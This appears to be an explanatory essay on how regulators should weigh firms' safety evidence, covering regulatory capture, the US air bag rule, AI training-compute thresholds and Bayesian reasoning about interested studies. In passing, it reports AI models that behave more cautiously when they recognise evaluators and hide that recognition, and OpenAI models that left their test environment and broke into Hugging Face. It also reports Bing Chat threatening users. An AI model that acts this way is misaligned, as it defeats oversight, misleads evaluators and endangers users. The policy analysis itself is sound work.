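# How regulators should weigh developers' safety evidence that contradicts their assumptions

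## Why regulators depend on evidence from the firms they regulate

Government safety regulators decide whether companies may sell products such as medicines, cars and aircraft, and on what terms. Most of what they know about a product comes from the company that makes it. A drug company pays for the trials of its own drug and sends the regulator the results. An American carmaker crash-tests its own cars and certifies that they meet the standard. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company makes money if its product is judged safe. The company's evidence is harder to judge when it contradicts what the regulator already believes. The regulator may have misjudged the risk, or the company may be misleading the regulator or itself, and the agency has to decide which while people are using the product or going without it.

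Regulators tolerate this dependence because the developer, the firm that makes the product, usually has the best data. It owns the product, so nobody else can take it apart or test it before release without the firm's permission or a legal order. It also pays for the tests, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a new drug. When something fails, the complaint or crash log tends to reach the firm first, and the firm largely decides what happens next. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that sometimes threatened its users after its launch in February 2023. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report, so other researchers could not learn which decisions had led to the behaviour.

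Outsiders struggle to fill the gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, complain of a "dearth of technical expertise" in government. Universities have more, but they are not fully separate from the industry. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top twenty organisations by papers accepted in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference.

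### Evidence and the ways of checking it

A regulator's prior is what it believes about a risk, and how strongly, before it sees the developer's evidence. Developer evidence is safety data, analysis or argument that the firm produced or paid for, including university trials it funded. Crediting that evidence means letting it change a regulatory decision, wholly or in part.

Several different checks can come before credit, and it is easy to mistake one for another. A case in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) helps to separate them. In 2017 hundreds of American hospitals began using a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal tests. A study published in 2021 found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and raised a great many false alarms. Hospitals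 rather than a regulator had decided to trust the tool, but a regulator would have had the same checks to choose from:

- Verification is checking that the data and facts a developer reports are true and complete. Here that would mean asking whether the internal test happened as described and whether anyone had left patients out.
- Reanalysis is an outsider's fresh analysis of the developer's own data.
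- Replication is a new study by someone else that tests the same claim on new data, which is roughly what the 2021 study did.
- Adversarial review is review by a qualified party whose task is to find where the developer's case fails. Such a reviewer might ask whether the tool's alarms came early enough to be any use to a doctor.

A claim can pass verification and still mislead. The same committee paper describes a tool that Toronto used in 2022 to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe. The developer claimed 90 percent accuracy, yet the beaches stayed open on 64 percent of the days when the water was unsafe, and officials never overrode the tool. These figures can both be true. If ten days in a hundred-day season are unsafe, a tool that misses six of them but gets all ninety safe days right is 94 percent accurate and close to useless for its purpose. Verification would only confirm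 the accuracy figure, so an adversarial reviewer is needed to object that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure.

### Capture

Regulatory capture is the shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's. The best-known account is the economist George Stigler's. His 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. One of Stigler's examples was the limits on truck size and weight that every American state had by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways. He found looser weight limits in states where farms had more trucks, where the roads were better, and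 where rail hauls were longer, so that trucks threatened the railways less. He was willing to infer the purpose of rules from patterns like these, which showed who gained.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this reasoning finds capture far too easily, because almost any rule makes somebody better off. They ask anyone alleging capture to meet three conditions. The accuser must offer a falsifiable account of the public interest, for which Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the purposes that legislators wrote into statute. Policy must have shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. And the industry must have intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. It is weak if the public is still better off with the regulation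 than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with the regulation scrapped or replaced wholesale.

When an agency drops a warning because the firm's data turned out to be right, the firm profits. That profit already looks suspicious on Stigler's reasoning, but on Carpenter and Moss's test it isn't enough to prove capture. They admit that their test will miss some real cases because it requires intent. For example, it would not count an inspector who drifts towards the company's view after years of friendly contact if nobody at the company had planned it.

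### Two errors, and who pays for them

A regulator can harm the public by dismissing a true finding as well as by crediting a false one, even when the finding is reassuring, though the harm from a wrongful dismissal is usually thought to fall only on the company. If an agency wrongly accepts that a drug is harmless, patients get hurt. If it wrongly refuses to accept that a drug is harmless, the company loses sales, but some patients also go without a treatment that would have helped them. Those patients seldom find out, so they seldom complain, and an agency that worries about blame will tend to worry about them less.

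If a firm reports a danger and the agency wrongly dismisses the warning, the public remains exposed, and the firm may avoid an expensive recall. Believing a false alarm takes a useful product away from people, which hurts both the firm and its customers.

A firm's incentives also depend on whether it can sell its product while the regulator decides. A new medicine stays off the market until the agency is satisfied, so its maker wants its evidence accepted quickly, whereas the maker of a product already on sale gains from every month the agency spends asking for more proof. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who, testifying about tobacco in 1965, told the US Congress that it should act only on "reasonably positive evidence". They see the same demand in recent calls for "evidence-based" AI policy, and they object that a high bar for acting can block the rules that would get evidence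 from companies. Supporters of those calls reasonably argue that policies that commit a government heavily and are hard to undo should rest on strong evidence. The two views may be closer than they sound, because a rule that makes firms disclose what they know does much less damage than a ban if the risk turns out to be small.

### Four kinds of conflict

A developer may say that its product is safer than the regulator assumes, as Pfizer did with its stop-smoking drug varenicline after the US Food and Drug Administration warned of serious psychiatric side effects. Outsiders are most inclined to discount what a firm says when, as in this case, its evidence supports its own interest.

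A firm's evidence may instead show that its product is riskier than anyone outside the firm had assumed. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Firms have little reason to invent such incidents, which makes their reports easier to believe, but they still choose when to disclose them and how much to reveal. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

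Sometimes a developer objects to the rule itself. Carmakers told American regulators that air bags powerful enough to restrain an unbelted man, as the standard then required, endangered children and small adults. Such evidence is awkward for an agency to judge because the agency wrote the rule and has its own reputation at stake.

A developer may also hold adverse findings that it has not disclosed. Boeing, for example, failed to tell the Federal Aviation Administration how slowly one of Boeing's test pilots had reacted, in a simulator, to a misfire of the 737 MAX's flight-control software. A regulator that doesn't know such evidence exists can't weigh it, and so keeps its existing assumptions.

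### What is different about AI

AI models change too quickly for a regulator to study one version for years, as it can with medicines and aircraft. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how this undermined the main threshold in SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, on the theory that more training makes a model more capable and so more dangerous. That same month OpenAI released o1, which did better largely because it used more computation to think when answering a user's question. A small version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Within months a newer small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Outsiders did not know how much computation had gone into training any of these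 models, so a regulator would have needed the developer's own figures even to decide whether a rule applied to a model.

Agreed measures of safety are also scarce. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of an AI model. Casper and colleagues cite a review of harmlessness tests for AI models, which found that many of them mostly tracked models' general capability. A developer can report a rising score on such a test in good faith and still have shown very little about safety.

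A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Krywko describes an experiment from August 2026 by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, which gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. When the person seemed to work at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically. The effects were small on average, but the shift is now harder to detect because newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they recognise the person, as older ones sometimes did. Volkswagen's diesel cars polluted less during emissions tests because engineers had written software for that purpose. An AI model can behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so an honest developer can unknowingly submit misleading results.

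Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about thirty AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that random sampling is enough, because it cannot reveal problems before they occur. Either way, the developer usually holds the records of ordinary use.

### Who regulates or tests frontier AI

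Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It has no statutory power to demand access to a model and works by agreement with the companies. Existing regulators can compel firms within their own fields, as the Information Commissioner can on personal data, but Britain has no statute on the safety of frontier models.

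The US federal government also relies on companies' consent to test their models. Its testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. A presidential order asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and the White House finished a framework for the testing in August 2026. The framework is voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published it. CAISSI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS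 News' *AP sources* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission can compel documents from almost any company, but it does so under consumer protection law, which gives it no say over whether a model is safe to release.

Some American states have gone further. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish and report. Neither law gives state officials a right to test a model themselves.

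The European Union has by far the strongest powers. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand information and that firms risk a fine if their answers are incomplete or misleading. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office can also conduct its own evaluation of a model, either because the information it obtained was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include source code, model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), and anything the developer's own employees can reach. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off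 the market on a prima facie finding that the developer broke the law. Fines run up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that it could recall a model in an extreme case (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). National authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforce other parts of the Act.

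The unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Its parent office began enforcement on 24 August by sending the developers formal letters asking for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

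## Write down the regulator's assumption and what would change it

A regulator that receives evidence against one of its assumptions should start by writing the assumption down. Many assumptions remain only as a number in a rule, such as a test speed or a threshold, and officials keep enforcing the number after the reasons for it no longer apply. The American rule that kept twin-engined airliners within sixty minutes of an airport, for instance, dated from the piston-engine era and stayed in force for decades after that era ended.

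The record needn't be longer than a page. It should state the assumption, where it came from, the conditions it was meant to cover, the developer's rival claim, and the decision that depends on the disagreement. It should also state what result would change the regulator's mind and what result would change the developer's. Both sides have to settle these criteria before the data come in, because afterwards either can usually find a reason to ignore a result it dislikes.

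American air bags are a good example because the carmakers were right about something important and the regulator had sensible reasons not to believe them.

### Why the test led to forceful bags

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the safety standards for cars sold in the United States. From the late 1980s it required carmakers to protect people in frontal crashes even if those people did nothing to protect themselves. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997) describes the test, in which a car hit a barrier at up to 30 mph with dummies the build of an average man in the front seats. Measurements from each dummy's head and chest had to stay within set limits, both when the dummies wore seat belts and when they didn't.

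Testing air bags without belts made sense at the time. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) puts American belt use in the early 1980s at under 15 percent. Most of the people dying in crashes were unbelted, so a bag that worked only for belted people would not have prevented most of the deaths.

An airbag has very little time to inflate. For roughly the first 50 milliseconds of a 30 mph barrier crash, the people inside stay in their seats while the front of the car crumples. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds the cabin stops, and anyone without a belt keeps moving at close to 30 mph. The bag has to be full before that person reaches it, with enough gas to stop a grown man's chest from hitting the steering wheel, so it bursts out of its cover at high pressure. Someone sitting well back is out of its reach at that stage, but someone within two or three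 inches of the cover takes the full force.

Children were often that close to the air bag. Drivers brake before most crashes serious enough to set off an air bag, and braking throws an unbelted child forward against the dashboard. An infant in a rear-facing seat is close to the bag throughout the journey. Short drivers also tend to sit near the wheel to reach the pedals.

### A warning from companies that had fought the air bag

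Carmakers had been warning since the 1970s about the danger air bags posed to children and small adults, and some research supported them. Kahane cites laboratory studies from 1972 and 1974 on children standing or sitting too near an air bag, and a 1982 paper on where unbelted children would be at impact. NHTSA knew about the risk, worried mainly about infants, and weighed it against the expected benefits. In 1980 it concluded that air bags would, on balance, give "substantial crash protection to small children".

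The companies had also spent years trying to avoid fitting air bags. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had dropped its requirement for automatic protection without good enough reasons, and wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". Such an industry would be expected to warn about children whether or not the danger was real, so NHTSA had reason to discount the warning. But it still should have checked the claim, which was fairly easy to do with a child-sized dummy and a deploying bag.

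It would have helped NHTSA to separate the companies' factual claim from the policy they wanted. They wanted a weaker air bag requirement or none, but their factual claim was only that a bag strong enough to stop an unbelted man could kill a child who was touching its cover. NHTSA could have accepted that claim and still required air bags.

Passenger air bags became common only in the early 1990s, so for years there were few real crashes to learn from. In a May 1995 press release, NHTSA still promised "excellent supplemental protection" for most children. By the end of that year the agency had traced 30 deaths to air bags in crashes the victims should otherwise have survived. Its crash statistics also showed that air bags were raising the overall risk of death for children up to about age ten.

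By February 1997, NHTSA had counted 38 children, 21 drivers and two adult passengers killed by air bags, against an estimated 1,828 lives saved. Driver bags had saved about 1,639 people and killed 21, while passenger bags had saved about 189 and killed 40. The assumption that "air bags save far more people than they kill" was true of both seats, but by a much smaller margin for the passenger seat, where children sat.

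NHTSA kept no record of the kind proposed here. The table below shows what one might have looked like in January 1997. The last two rows are a reconstruction of what each side could reasonably have accepted.

| Entry | Air bags, January 1997 |
|---|---|
| Assumption | A bag that protects an unbelted man at 30 mph is good for nearly everyone in the front seat |
| Origin | Estimates of risk and benefit from the 1970s and 1980s |
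| Conditions its authors had in mind | Fewer than 15 percent of people wearing belts; occupants sitting well back from the bag |
| Carmakers' rival claim | The test forces them to fit bags that kill children and small adults; gentler bags would spare those people and still protect the rest |
| Decision that turns on it | Whether to relax or replace the unbelted test |
| Would change NHTSA's mind | Gentler bags cut the deaths that bags cause, with no clear rise in other deaths |
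| Would change the carmakers' minds | Affordable bags pass the 30 mph test without injuring a child dummy placed against the dashboard |

By 1997, belt use had risen to about 68 percent in state surveys, so the unbelted people the test was designed for had become a minority on the road. But when NHTSA looked again in 2000, they still made up more than two-thirds of those killed in frontal crashes.

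### Two concessions to the carmakers

In March 1997 NHTSA gave the companies most of what they had asked for. It temporarily let them certify the protection of unbelted people with a sled test that their trade association had proposed. The test puts the car through a standard deceleration lasting 125 milliseconds, which is much gentler than a typical car's deceleration in a barrier crash. NHTSA expected the companies to reduce the power of their air bags by 20 to 35 percent on average.

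Most commenters were in favour. Public Citizen, a consumer group, supported the change provided it had a time limit. The Center for Auto Safety, another consumer group, opposed it, arguing that the sled test was far too lenient and that many more adults would die.

NHTSA returned to the question three years later, after Congress had told it to improve protection for people of every size and reduce the danger from air bags. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) restored the barrier test and added new tests with dummies representing small women and children. For the top speed of the unbelted barrier test, the agency chose 25 mph over 30 mph.

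The agency gave uncertainty as its reason. By April 2000 it had confirmed 158 deaths from air bags, 92 of them children, and it did not know whether makers could build bags that met a 30 mph test and were also safe for a child sitting too close. It decided the doubt was "best resolved at this point in favor of minimizing risk", meaning the risk to the people whom air bags had been killing. It also described 25 mph as an interim choice and planned to collect data for several years before making a final one. This is close to what a good record would contain, but the rule's summary includes no result that would have raised the speed back to 30 mph. Without one, it is hard to tell when an interim decision should end.

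### Public Citizen's reply

Public Citizen disputed that the test was to blame. Its president, Joan Claybrook, had run NHTSA in the late 1970s and championed air bags there. The group argued that carmakers already had safer designs but had chosen cheaper ones, and that a lower test speed would lead to more deaths.

The first part of this has a good deal of support in NHTSA's own documents. The standard set limits for the dummies and left the design of the bag to the makers, who could recess it deeper in the steering wheel, fold it differently, or fit internal straps to limit how far it came out. NHTSA found that few cars had recessed driver bags in the early 1990s, whereas almost half of the models it surveyed from 1997 and 1998 did. Some makers had also reduced the power of some of their bags before the 1997 rule, when cars still had to pass the 30 mph barrier test. The carmakers were therefore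 making two claims, one with much better evidence than the other. Nobody could deny by 1997 that some bags that passed the test were dangerous to children, but it was much more doubtful that the test left makers no reasonable alternative. This doesn't prove that cost was the motive, but an agency that had written the claim down could have asked each company which designs it had tested and what it had paid for the one it used.

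The argument about speed is partly physics. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an unbelted person carries 44 percent more of it at 30 mph than at 25 mph. Most of the lives air bags save are also in moderate and fast crashes, and NHTSA estimated in 2000 that 72 percent of the people they had saved were unbelted. A bag tuned for a slower test might not have saved some of those people. NHTSA gave more weight to a death caused by a bag than to a death that a stronger bag would have prevented. Many people would agree, but this is a moral judgement as well as a technical one, and Public Citizen was entitled to object.

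### What happened to the death rates

Kahane's evaluation compared cars certified by the sled test with cars from the model years just before. He worked for NHTSA, so the agency was evaluating its own decision, but it had published its forecasts beforehand, and the study checks them against the results.

The weaker bags protected children better than NHTSA had expected, which supported the carmakers' prediction. The agency had forecast that weaker bags would cut deaths caused by air bags among children aged 1 to 12 by 44 percent. Among all children up to 12, the rate fell by 83 percent. From 1998 to 2003, air bags killed 75 children in cars with the older bags and 15 in cars with sled-certified bags, although the newer cars had spent more time on the road. Comparing the same calendar years matters because parents were also moving children into the back seat, which would have made any new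 bag look good in a before-and-after comparison. Children's risk of dying from any cause in the front seat in a frontal crash was 45 percent lower with the newer bags.

For adults, the Center for Auto Safety had predicted a substantial increase in deaths. NHTSA had thought the risk to unbelted adults might rise by anything from almost nothing to 16 percent. The risk turned out to be 5 percent higher for unbelted drivers, 7 percent lower for unbelted passengers, and 5 percent lower for both belted drivers and belted passengers. None of these differences was statistically significant.

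Kahane concluded that the newer bags had preserved the life-saving benefits of the old ones. That is the most natural reading of his results, but his 95 percent confidence interval for drivers as a whole ran from a 5 percent fall in risk to a 4 percent rise. Far more drivers than children die in the front seats of cars. Between 1990 and 2003, 29,361 drivers died in frontal crashes in cars with the older bags. Four percent of that is about 1,170 people, eight times the 146 children whom those bags killed over the same period. The study rules out the disaster that some critics feared, but drivers could still have suffered harm larger than the gain to children, or gained a benefit of similar size.

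It also does not refute Public Citizen's two arguments. Peak pressure in the bags fell by only 13 percent on average, and some makers changed other things, such as the type of inflator, so part of the improvement may have come from designs that the old test would have allowed. The study measured the effect of the 1997 change in cars that had passed the sled test, so it does not directly show whether 25 mph was a better choice than 30 for the barrier test that followed.

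Given the record above, NHTSA would have had an answer to its question about children, and it should have credited the carmakers' evidence on that point. It would still have lacked an answer about the speed, and the carmakers' success on children was not a reason to believe them about the speed.

### The same record for an AI rule

AI law's version of the 30 mph test is a count of the computing operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

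Legislators had practical reasons for basing the threshold on training compute, besides the theory behind SB 1047 that more training makes a model more capable. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies. Legislators only had to believe that compute would pick out roughly the right models, not that it was itself dangerous.

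Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has now published evidence against that belief. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He credits rapid improvement in training methods. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, notes a later clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning, the stage after the initial training on text in which a model learns from feedback on its answers. SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so a model below 10^26 on Anthropic's count should be below it on California's.

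The word "most" matters, though. Another commenter in the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's strongest models used more than 10^26 operations and that some of its earlier 2026 models used less. If so, the threshold still covers the models that regulators care about most. Anthropic would also still have to publish a safety framework under SB 53, because that duty applies to any large developer that has trained even one model above the threshold. It would not have to publish a report on each new model below the threshold.

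Kaplan's article also bears on a related proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies pace their work by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of the figures. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. These comparisons are rough, since the two companies measure loss on different text. They count against any rule based only on the first stage of training, but only indirectly against one that adds up all the stages.

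One apparent failure of SB 53 probably doesn't belong in this argument. According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, California said that the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That threshold concerns which incidents a company must report, so a regulator could move the compute line a long way without changing California's conclusion.

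### Which way Anthropic's interest runs

In the air bag case, the carmakers clearly wanted a cheaper rule, and their evidence supported one. Anthropic's interest is less clear. Developers have fewer duties in California and New York for models below 10^26, so a company that wanted to keep it that way had reason not to publish the figure. Kaplan published it anyway, which gave legislators a reason to lower the threshold and makes his statement more believable.

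But Anthropic may want a lower threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports a claim by David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, that the company wrote a federal bill that would set the threshold at 10^25. Sacks argues that the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies, and that the costs would give better-funded laboratories an advantage. This is Stigler's account of regulation applied to AI, and it would make Kaplan's disclosure evidence that favours the company. Sacks also has an interest, since venture capitalists make money from start-ups.

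Kaplan's figures also weaken part of Sacks's case. On 30 November, Sacks said that 10^25 FLOPs was about 100 times below leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If several models at or near the frontier took less than 10^26, a threshold of 10^25 is less than ten times below them. The complaint about small companies might still be right, but that depends on how many of them will soon cross 10^25 and what compliance would cost them.

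Anthropic's preferred alternative is to judge models by what they can do, including whether they can evade monitoring, and to give independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes. Evidence that compute is a poor guide makes that proposal more persuasive. But the access would be a real burden on Anthropic, so the proposal isn't simply a request for a lighter rule. A regulator can write down what the company has claimed and ask for the numbers behind it, since working out the company's motives wouldn't settle the matter.

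| Entry | Training compute, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Models above 10^25 operations (EU) or 10^26 (California and New York) are the ones that need regulating |
| Origin | A period in which bigger training runs reliably produced more capable models |
| Conditions its authors had in mind | Efficiency improving slowly enough for a fixed line to keep its meaning |
| Anthropic's rival claim | Models below 10^26 have advanced the frontier, so compute alone is a poor guide |
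| Decision that turns on it | Whether to lower the line, replace it, or add a test of capability |
| Would change the regulators' minds | Confirmed totals from several developers, showing models below the line that match regulated ones on tests of dangerous capability |
| Would change Anthropic's mind | An outside count that puts its frontier models above 10^26, or tests in which models below the line consistently lag |

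The entry for what would change the regulators' minds requires more information than Kaplan supplied. He described most of one company's models but didn't give a figure for each. A regulator would want to know which models fell below the threshold and how dangerous they were. It would want the same information from OpenAI and Google, whose methods may be less efficient.

Current laws leave some room to act on an answer. The European Commission can change its 10^25 threshold, and it can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk, so the EU has in effect written half of the record into law. In California, SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027, four weeks after Kaplan's article came out, and every year after that.

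## Calculate how far an interested party's finding should move the regulator

A regulator that has written down its assumption can also use Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, to estimate how much a developer's study should change its confidence in that assumption. The regulator has to supply a few numbers, which are usually rough guesses, but even rough guesses show which doubts about the study matter most and how much more evidence would settle them.

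Suppose the maker of a weedkiller says it doesn't harm bees. The regulator thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that this is true, because similar chemicals have killed bees. The maker then runs a field study and concludes that the weedkiller is safe for bees. If it is safe, a study of this design has an 80 percent chance of showing this (its power). If it is harmful, the study still has a 5 percent chance of clearing it by bad luck (its false positive rate).

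The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the report is if the product is safe than if it is unsafe. Here it is 80 divided by 5, or 16. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, and a 10 percent chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The posterior odds, meaning the odds after seeing the evidence, come from one multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 16 = 16/9

Odds of 16 to 9 equal a probability of 64 percent. Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 weedkillers like this one, 100 would be safe and 900 harmful. The study would clear 80 of the safe ones and 45 of the harmful ones, so 80 of the 125 it cleared would be safe. The other 45, or 36 percent of those cleared, would kill bees, even though the false positive rate is only 5 percent.

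### One success out of five studies

Suppose the maker ran five such studies and submitted one that went well. A harmful weedkiller has a 5 percent chance of passing any one study but a 23 percent chance of passing at least one of the five. A safe weedkiller is almost certain to pass at least one. The likelihood ratio falls to about 4.4 and the posterior to 33 percent. An inspector who checked only the submitted study could miss the problem, because the study itself could be sound.

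The 33 percent figure assumes that the regulator knows about the other four studies but not their results. If it learned that all four had failed, the probability that the weedkiller is safe would drop to about a third of one percent, because a safe weedkiller would hardly ever fail four studies out of five. If three of the four had succeeded, the probability would rise above 99.9 percent. The missing reports therefore matter far more than the one the maker sent in. Often the regulator doesn't know how many studies there were, which is one reason to make firms register studies before they start.

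### A study that would have reported "safe" regardless

A study can also have a flaw that guarantees a favourable result, even if nobody intended it. For instance, the maker's staff might have put the hives upwind of the sprayed field, so that the bees were never exposed to the chemical.

If there is a 20 percent chance of such a flaw, a safe weedkiller gets a favourable report 84 percent of the time (the 20 percent of studies that are flawed, plus four-fifths of the rest). A harmful one gets a favourable report 24 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 3.5, and the posterior probability that the weedkiller is safe is 28 percent.

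The regulator should also trust the study less after seeing its favourable result, because a flaw is a more likely explanation for that result than a safe weedkiller. Given the regulator's doubts about the weedkiller, the chance of a favourable report was 30 percent, and flawed studies account for 20 of those 30 percentage points. The result therefore raises the chance that this study is flawed from 20 percent to 67 percent.

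Suppose the regulator then sends someone to check where the hives stood and whether the spraying records are genuine. If the check cuts the chance of a flaw to 2 percent, the posterior rises to 56 percent. A second study of the same quality, by another team whose mistakes are unrelated to the first team's, raises it to 94 percent.

| What the regulator has | Chance of this evidence if safe | Chance if harmful | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
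|---|---|---|---|---|
| One study, taken at face value | 80% | 5% | 16 | 64% |
| One success picked from five studies | almost 100% | 23% | 4.4 | 33% |
| One study, 20% chance of a flaw | 84% | 24% | 3.5 | 28% |
| One study, 2% chance of a flaw | 80% | 6.9% | 11.7 | 56% |
| Two such studies with independent flaws | 65% | 0.5% | 136 | 94% |

The second study adds little unless it is independent of the first. If the maker repeats the unverified study with the hives in the same place, both studies share any flaw, and a second success moves the regulator only from 28.0 percent to 28.1. A bigger study has the same weakness. With a 20 percent chance of a flaw, even an otherwise perfect study can't have a likelihood ratio above 5, because a harmful product still passes at least one time in five.

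Likewise, if an AI model can recognise a certain kind of test, ten thousand more tests of that kind will show little about how it behaves in ordinary use.

### How sure is sure enough

The regulator still has to decide whether 56 percent, or 94, is enough to let farmers use the weedkiller. That depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly approving a harmful weedkiller would do nine times as much harm as wrongly refusing a safe one. If *p* is the probability that the weedkiller is safe, the expected harm is 9 × (1 − *p*) from approving it and 1 × *p* from refusing it. Approval has the lower expected harm once *p* is above 90 percent. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) gives the general formula: the threshold is the harm from a false positive (here, a wrongful approval) divided by the combined harm from both errors.

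At a threshold of 90 percent, the regulator should wait for the second study. Moving from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of 81. A single study with a 2 percent chance of a flaw can provide at most 50, however much the maker spends on making it larger.

Two officials can agree that the weedkiller has a 56 percent chance of being safe and disagree about approving it, because one cares more about lost harvests. MacCoun therefore treats the threshold as a matter of policy. He also mentions that researchers predicted mock jurors' verdicts better by asking how much the jurors disliked each kind of error than by asking how sure they needed to be, although neither method predicted well. If officials are like these jurors, an agency should debate how bad each kind of error would be and calculate the threshold from that, instead of picking a number because it sounds strict.

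### Findings against the firm's interest

If the maker's own study had reported dead bees, the 20 percent chance that the hives were upwind would not have weakened that evidence. With no flaw, a harmful weedkiller produces such a report 95 percent of the time and a safe one 20 percent of the time, a ratio of 4.75 in favour of harm. Flawed studies never report dead bees, so allowing for the flaw reduces both figures by a fifth, to 76 and 16 percent, and the ratio stays at 4.75. The same chance of a flaw cut the ratio for a favourable report from 16 to 3.5.

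Findings against a firm's interest deserve more weight because the regulator mainly fears errors that favour the firm, and those errors can't explain a report that hurts it. An adverse finding from the firm deserves as much weight as the same finding from a university.

*Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* (Eidels, 2023) considers two researchers who each publish an experiment supporting theory A, one a supporter of the theory and the other a career-long opponent. Eidels leaves open whether readers should give the opponent's result more weight. Eidels thinks that seems unfair if both laboratories were equally rigorous, but still finds the opponent's result oddly compelling. The weedkiller calculation suggests that both reactions are right. The two results would count equally if readers knew that neither study was flawed. But readers don't know that, and the flaws they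 would suspect in a supporter's work are ones that favour theory A.

The argument only works if the regulator knows which finding the interested party would prefer. Anthropic's disclosure about training compute was hard to weigh because a lower threshold might have suited the company. Similarly, the weedkiller's maker might be happy to condemn its old product if the patent were about to expire and it had a replacement to sell.

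### When silence is bad news

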